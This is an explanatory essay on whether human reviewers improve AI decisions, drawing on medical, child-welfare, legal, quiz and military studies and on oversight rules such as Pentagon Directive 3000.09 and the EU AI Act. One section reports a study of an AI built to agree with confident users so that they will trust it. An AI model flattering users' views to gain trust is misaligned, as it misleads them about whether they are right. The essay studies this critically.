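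Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm, and researchers will need longer follow-up to tell.

MASAI is excellent evidence that reassigning radiologists can improve on the usual arrangement. It had no AI-alone arm, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also changed the number of readers and introduced the marks at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

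### AI systems that agree in order to be trusted

Developers can also change the AI to suit the person. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) start from the idea that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they are unsure and need its help. In the paper's model, a confident person always keeps their own answer. An unsure person follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases in which the AI agrees with them.

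Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time in cases where people are unsure, and people alone are right 50% of the time. If they follow the AI in 60% of these cases, their accuracy is 68%. If they come to trust the AI enough to follow it in 90% of them, their accuracy rises to 77%.

The researchers trained one model to agree with people where people tend to be confident, and another to be right where people tend to be unsure. The system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. The researchers proved that this works nearly as well as it would if the system knew the person's real confidence, provided both models' confidence is accurate. Deferral also requires accurate confidence.

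The test used photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. Accuracy was 75.1% with the system and 69.1% with a standard AI. The reported gain of "up to 9%" is this six-point difference as a share of 69.1%.

The researchers simulated all the human decisions in that test, using an earlier survey and the model of trust described above, so the result partly follows from their assumptions. The switching system gave the most accurate combination in the test, but it also made the case for removing the person much stronger. On its own, it was right 82.6% of the time, and adding the simulated person lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. With the standard AI, the loss was 0.7 points.

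If the AI agrees with confident people because it has learned to imitate them, they may also take its agreement as evidence that they are right. This does no harm in the model, where confident people ignore the AI anyway, but some real users might have reconsidered if the AI had disagreed.

### Screeners who saw past a wrong score

Some reviewers improve on a system because they can check the facts behind its output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

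The county later discovered that a fault had fed the software some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call and could look up the records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) credits their access to the correct records for many of the better decisions. This arrangement protects against corrupted data, which a reviewer who sees only the score can't detect.

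The study is good evidence that experienced staff can notice a faulty system in real work. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers judged the overrides against a recalculated score, which can itself be wrong about a child. The workers followed wrong scores less often, but this doesn't establish that their overrides as a whole made the decisions better than the software's.

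### Checking a quotation instead of searching a file

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a company sues over a debt and the defendant never responds. A court must still check that the company has met the legal requirements, such as proving the date of the last payment. The case files average about 55 pages, and research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each.

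The researchers built an assistant that judges each requirement and quotes the passage it relied on, with a link to the page. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7% and students with the assistant 93.7%. The assistant also made the students about 26% faster.

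Students using the assistant outperformed the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but by only one to three points each, and the advantage was not statistically significant. Still, they didn't make it worse, whereas most reviewers paired with a stronger AI in the pooled experiments did. The students accepted some wrong recommendations that they would probably have rejected unaided, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

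This is probably because a reviewer can check a quoted date in seconds but might have to read dozens of pages to find it. The quotation also gives the reviewer something besides their own opinion to compare with the recommendation. However, the study didn't test the assistant without quotations, so its results don't show whether the quotations made the difference. Quotations are also less helpful if the AI has overlooked the relevant passage.

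### Question-answering teams

The clearest case of people beating strong AI advice comes from a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI systems. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and discussed what to submit.

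| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AIs | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Either AI right, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players' final answer | 81.7% |

The third row is a very demanding baseline because it assumes someone always knows which AI to believe. The players beat it partly because they kept 98% of their own right answers. In 5.5% of cases, they also found an answer that neither they nor the AIs had started with.

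Three features probably helped. Quiz players can often recognise a right answer even if they couldn't have produced it. The players also had two AIs to compare. Finally, the organisers had asked for questions that exploited the different weaknesses of people and AI, so the errors overlapped less than usual. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and players might add much less to newer ones.

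On another type of question, an AI could answer without asking the team, unless the team had muted it for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. People controlled when the system could act but did not have to review each answer.

### Explanations, confidence scores, reflection and training

Designers often keep ordinary review and try to improve the reviewer. Their most popular method is to add explanations to the AI's advice, but the results are mostly disappointing. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, dermatologists identified skin cancer no more accurately when the advice came with explanations than when it didn't. The tiebreak beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and roughly tied in two. It lost in the other three, which all involved detecting fake hotel reviews, a task people could barely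 do unaided. In the Israeli targeting experiments, explanations made people more willing to approve strikes, but nobody knows whether they approved the right ones.

One reason is that people judge explanations by the wrong features. Gor and colleagues found that an AI was more likely to be right when its explanation showed sound reasoning and an understanding of the question, but players responded more to quotations and familiar wording. Citing specific clues was the only feature that both predicted a right answer and won players' trust. Players were about 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited such clues. This fits the court study, but the researchers did not randomly vary the kind of explanation in either study.

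Displayed confidence helps only if it is accurate and comparable between systems. When players chose an answer because of the AIs' confidence scores, they were right 52.3% of the time. One AI gave "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Agreement between the two AIs was a much better guide, although agreement could also mislead. When one AI repeated the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

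A common way to make reviewers reflect is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This stops them from simply copying the AI's answer, but it also gives them one of their own to defend. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The quiz players also answered first and did very well, so committing first doesn't have to be harmful, at least when people then discuss the alternatives as a group.

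Training also has a mixed record. Twenty hours of instruction did not stop planted errors from misleading the Pakistani physicians. Practice may work better. When the two AIs in the tournament disagreed, players picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. They could see how their AIs had performed, which fits the earlier reanalysis suggesting that people need feedback to learn when to trust a system. But the questions also changed from round to round, and the amount of practice was not randomly assigned.

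### Which designs would work in combat?

The tiebreak would be hard to use in missile defence. If each judgement takes 12 seconds, settling a disagreement takes 24, longer than the 15 seconds that Patriot crews had to veto an engagement. Two people could judge every track at the same time, but that doubles the staff. Even with no deadline, if a third of cases need a tiebreak, each case takes 16 seconds of human work on average. With a new case every 15 seconds, one person could not keep up.

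Deferral reduces the load. If the AI handled 80% of those cases itself, a person would get one every 75 seconds on average, and about 12% of answers would take longer than 30 seconds, compared with 61% if the person had to approve everything. However, an enemy can use decoys and unfamiliar tactics to make the AI confidently wrong, or unsure about many tracks at once. Military users also see far fewer confirmed outcomes than a screening programme does, so they would find it harder to check whether the AI's confidence is reliable.

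Muting takes no time during an engagement if commanders decide beforehand when the system may act alone. They would need to know how it performs in those conditions. The quiz players learned this about their own system by watching it fail. A system that adapts to its user also takes no extra time, but its developers would have to collect many examples of how operators judge similar cases and how sure they feel.

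Most of these designs are feasible for planned strikes, which usually leave hours for checking. A second analyst could assess a target without seeing the AI's recommendation, and a targeting system could cite the images and reports it relied on. Neither would help if the analysts and the system all relied on the same outdated file. To catch that error, an analyst would need a separate, recent source, as the Allegheny call workers had when they listened to the caller.

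## The dispute over requiring a human decision

Institutions can't always choose freely among these designs, because laws and policies often require them to involve a person. A rule may require a person to decide before the system acts. It may require only human judgement somewhere in the process, such as a commander setting limits hours beforehand. Or it may require evidence that human oversight works.

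Evidence that human reviewers can lower an AI system's performance counts against requiring a human decision only if the mistakes in the experiments resemble those that matter in use, and if accuracy is the main reason for involving a person. People who want to keep the requirement usually dispute at least one of these conditions.

### Accuracy and speed

The simplest argument for relaxing the requirement is that reviewers' mistakes kill people. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, a Small Wars Journal essay by retired US Army general Eric Wesley and defence technology executive Aaron Poynton, repeats a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. The Army could consider a young soldier ready to serve as a tank gunner if they told friend from foe on 80% of vehicle flash cards, while experimental algorithms scored about 98.8% on recognition tasks.

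By the override formula, a reviewer who corrected half of such an algorithm's errors would improve its accuracy only if they overturned fewer than about 0.6% of its correct answers. The gunner, who gets one card in five wrong, would almost certainly overturn more than that.

The gunner might still be worth having. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the roads in an area, 50 of them military, and the algorithm misidentifies 1.2% of each kind. It would target about 49 military vehicles and 11 civilian ones, so nearly one in five targets would be civilian. If each attack needed the gunner's approval, the gunner would stop about nine of the 11 wrong attacks and ten of the 49 right ones, assuming the gunner's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's. Total errors would rise slightly, but requiring approval would be worthwhile if attacking a civilian vehicle were even 10% worse than sparing a military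 one. In practice, the gunner would probably stop fewer wrong attacks, because smoke and darkness make the same vehicles hard for both the gunner and the algorithm to identify.

Military leaders also cite speed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that in 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, told senators that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. He wanted machines to do what they could "at the speed of relevance" and people to keep the decisions that were morally theirs. The argument is strong for missile defence, which was part of his job. The remarks about the SESU simulations support the general claim that slower forces lose much less well.

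Wesley and Poynton warn that limits on American weapons could make US forces more vulnerable if adversaries ignored them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls for a treaty to ban and regulate autonomous weapons, which would limit both sides. Wesley and Poynton reply that a treaty would matter only if countries could verify compliance and punish cheating.

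A requirement for a human decision would be difficult to verify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. An inspector would not be able to tell from examining the drone whether its owner would keep that step in a war.

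### Reviewers in name only

A required reviewer can also make a system look safer than it is. Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Doing so can add to the mental load on people already under stress, which makes accidents more likely. Kahn co-wrote both the West Point study and the comparison of Aegis and Patriot.

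Wesley and Poynton describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and gets a few seconds to confirm a target that the system has already tracked and classified. With no time for an independent check, the operator's approval may reassure the public without catching any errors.

Kahn's main example is the catapult launch of F/A-18s from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to try to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

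The catapult launch is a good example of a person being responsible for a machine without controlling it from moment to moment. It is less helpful for targeting, because engineers can test launches repeatedly under similar conditions and see at once whether they worked, and no enemy is trying to deceive the computer. Kahn wants armed forces to rely on testing, training and better procedures instead of assuming that a human in the loop will keep them safe. She doesn't conclude that weapons should choose their targets unsupervised.

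Someone can accept all this and still want to keep the requirement. If reviewers have only 20 seconds per target, as one officer said of Lavender, commanders could give them more time and approve fewer targets. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) suggests minimum review procedures and stricter human control over high-risk functions. These changes would slow a campaign, so the dispute would again be about how much speed matters.

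### New conditions and large-scale failures

A system that scores well in tests may not perform as well in war. If it makes no serious errors in 3,000 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a serious error. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

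The same uncertainty applies to the reviewer. Nobody has tested a soldier on 300,000 cases, and someone who has approved thousands of correct recommendations may not notice a disastrous one. Reviewers are most useful against errors that people find obvious, such as a system mistaking a school bus for a missile launcher, and least useful when the reviewer and the system rely on the same wrong information, as may have happened in Minab.

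Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they can't understand subtle signs of what people intend. A system's score on recognising vehicles doesn't measure its ability to understand those signs. But a person who approves strikes from a video feed may not see them either, and better systems could eventually learn to recognise some of them.

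A reviewer can also limit how much damage a fault does. Wesley and Poynton concede that machines can fail "opaquely and at scale". A decoy that fools one copy of the software, for example, may fool every copy. A reviewer who needs 12 seconds per approval can't approve more than 300 attacks an hour, however many the software proposes.

Wesley and Poynton would limit the harm by having a commander authorise the system in advance, for example to attack armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour. The commander would also set the minimum confidence the system needs to attack and the conditions under which it must stop. These limits still work if the enemy jams the link to the operator. However, they don't prevent wrong attacks within the authorised area and time, which a reviewer might catch.

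### Who answers for a mistake?

Some people would require a human to decide whether to use lethal force even if this made the results less accurate, because they think a person must answer for a killing. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons are so opaque and unpredictable that it would be hard to hold individual operators or developers accountable.

Kahn replies that armed forces already assign responsibility when ships run aground or planes crash, and will do the same for autonomous systems. Wesley and Poynton add that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to choose lawful targets and take precautions to protect civilians, but does not require a person to fire the weapon.

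An example from Just Security shows why this reply may not be enough. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

Requiring a person to give final approval wouldn't necessarily assign responsibility more fairly. An operator with a few seconds and no independent information could take the blame for a mistake they had no realistic chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

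DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer writing in a law journal, wants to keep human control but stop describing it in terms of loops. Whether a person is in the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and deciding when to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the car's speed and distance from other vehicles. The label also doesn't specify how much a person has to contribute, and it draws attention away from the people who designed the system or chose its limits.

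DiNapoli would instead require "meaningful human control" over how the Pentagon develops, selects and attacks targets, with different forms of control at different stages. This is a legal argument for human control without mandatory final approval. The phrase "meaningful human control" is as ambiguous as the Pentagon's own standard, according to Just Security, so its value would depend on the baseline test DiNapoli proposes.

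Governments disagree over similar wording. At a UN meeting in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that existing law already requires human judgement when distinguishing civilians from combatants and weighing civilian harm, and that no fixed threshold could suit every weapon.

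### Green's demand for evidence first

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, criticises oversight requirements on different grounds. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, mostly about civilian government. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and some required meaningful human involvement.

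Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable or unfair system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, which lets the agency and the vendor escape responsibility for the system's faults.

In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, when sentencing offenders. The court required warnings about the scores' limitations and based its decision partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the scores. But that freedom gives defendants little protection if judges can't tell which scores are wrong.

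Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to support any proposed human oversight with evidence that it works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. An agency that couldn't show that oversight worked might have to do without the algorithm rather than let it run alone.

This position fits the experiments best because it doesn't assume that a reviewer helps or harms. But an agency could easily claim success by showing that its staff do better with the algorithm than without it. Its tests would also need to compare the results with the AI working alone, weight each kind of error, and include some planted mistakes.

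Green's proposal would be harder to apply to weapons. Tests can't reproduce every rare disaster, and armed forces keep many of their systems secret. Congressional committees could examine classified evidence in place of the public, but they would depend heavily on what the Pentagon chose to test. Waiting for evidence would also lead to more civilian deaths if the new system would kill fewer civilians than the existing method.

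### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it. The directive allows both. When the Pentagon issued the current version, its official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. (Horowitz later co-wrote the West Point study.)

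The directive requires human judgement somewhere in the process, but not a human decision about each target. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says the department maintains in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop. That may be how US forces have used such weapons, but the directive doesn't require it.

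The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. The directive also requires testing the weapon under realistic conditions, but not comparing its results with and without a reviewer.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memo of January 9, 2026 may have weakened this policy. Human Rights Watch probably overstated the change when it wrote that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement, because the US delegation restated the standard in Geneva two months later. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the memo as requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints. On that account,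 the memo added no requirement for human decisions or for evidence of effective oversight, and it made it harder for vendors to impose such requirements themselves, as Anthropic tried to do for fully autonomous weapons.

A larger change may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

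The presidential memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and requires testing of AI systems. Its only reference to human oversight is a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is closer to human supervision ("on the loop") than to requiring a human decision ("in the loop").

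The memorandum may also have removed an explicit requirement for a human in the loop. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum rescinds the earlier memorandum behind that framework, along with its "associated guidance". Other policies may still impose the same restriction.

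### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several replacements or additions in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee put detailed rules, which Liang describes, into its draft of the annual defence bill. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026). Three House members introduced H.R. 9729, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Wesley and Poynton discuss.

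| Proposal | When a person must decide | Other human involvement | Checks and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Before any nuclear launch | People supervise and can intervene | System tests and a database of incidents |
| HALO Act | Before attacks on targets nobody has authorised | A named commander has ultimate control | Records, monitoring and approval before development |
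| H.R. 9729 | Approval is one option for lethal force | Oversight is another option | A second source for each target, for five years |

The HALO Act is stricter than the current directive in some ways. Under the bill, a specific group of targets could be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A drone that lost its link could still attack targets an authorised operator had already selected, but could not choose new ones. The bill would also require systems to record the operator's actions and the reasons for choosing a target, which would help investigators compare the machine's choice with the person's.

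The bill still wouldn't require someone to approve every attack. The accountable commander is the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, and can be held accountable for a whole "class of engagements". That officer would usually be too senior to check individual targets.

H.R. 9729 exempts missile defence, where waiting for approval can be most dangerous. Its second-source rule could expose errors that another approval would miss. But the rule requires only a source not generated exclusively by AI, so an outdated file compiled by a person might qualify.

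The Senate committee's bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add requirements for supervision, manual control and records. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, which is the clearest requirement for a human decision in any of these proposals and protects the kind of judgement that people admire in Petrov. The incident database would cover system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so the record would depend less on visible disasters. It could still miss wrong overrides, because a reviewer's rejection of a sound recommendation fits none of those categories. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

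The House committee's version of the defence bill is less specific: it would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it does not specify when a person must decide. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8, so the June provisions may have changed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency medical triage, Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively.

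The EU originally planned to apply these rules from August 2, 2026. Amendments negotiated that year moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 generally requires that a human be able to intervene, not that a human decide every case. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The word "effectively" brings the article closer to Green's position than the Pentagon's directive is. The Act requires developers to assess the oversight measures their system needs, but it does not expressly require them to show by experiment that overseers improve the results.

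The Act does require a human decision for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Two people like the reviewer in the first section would each catch half of the false matches and reject a tenth of the true ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to confirm a match would stop 75% of the false matches, but also 19% of the true ones.
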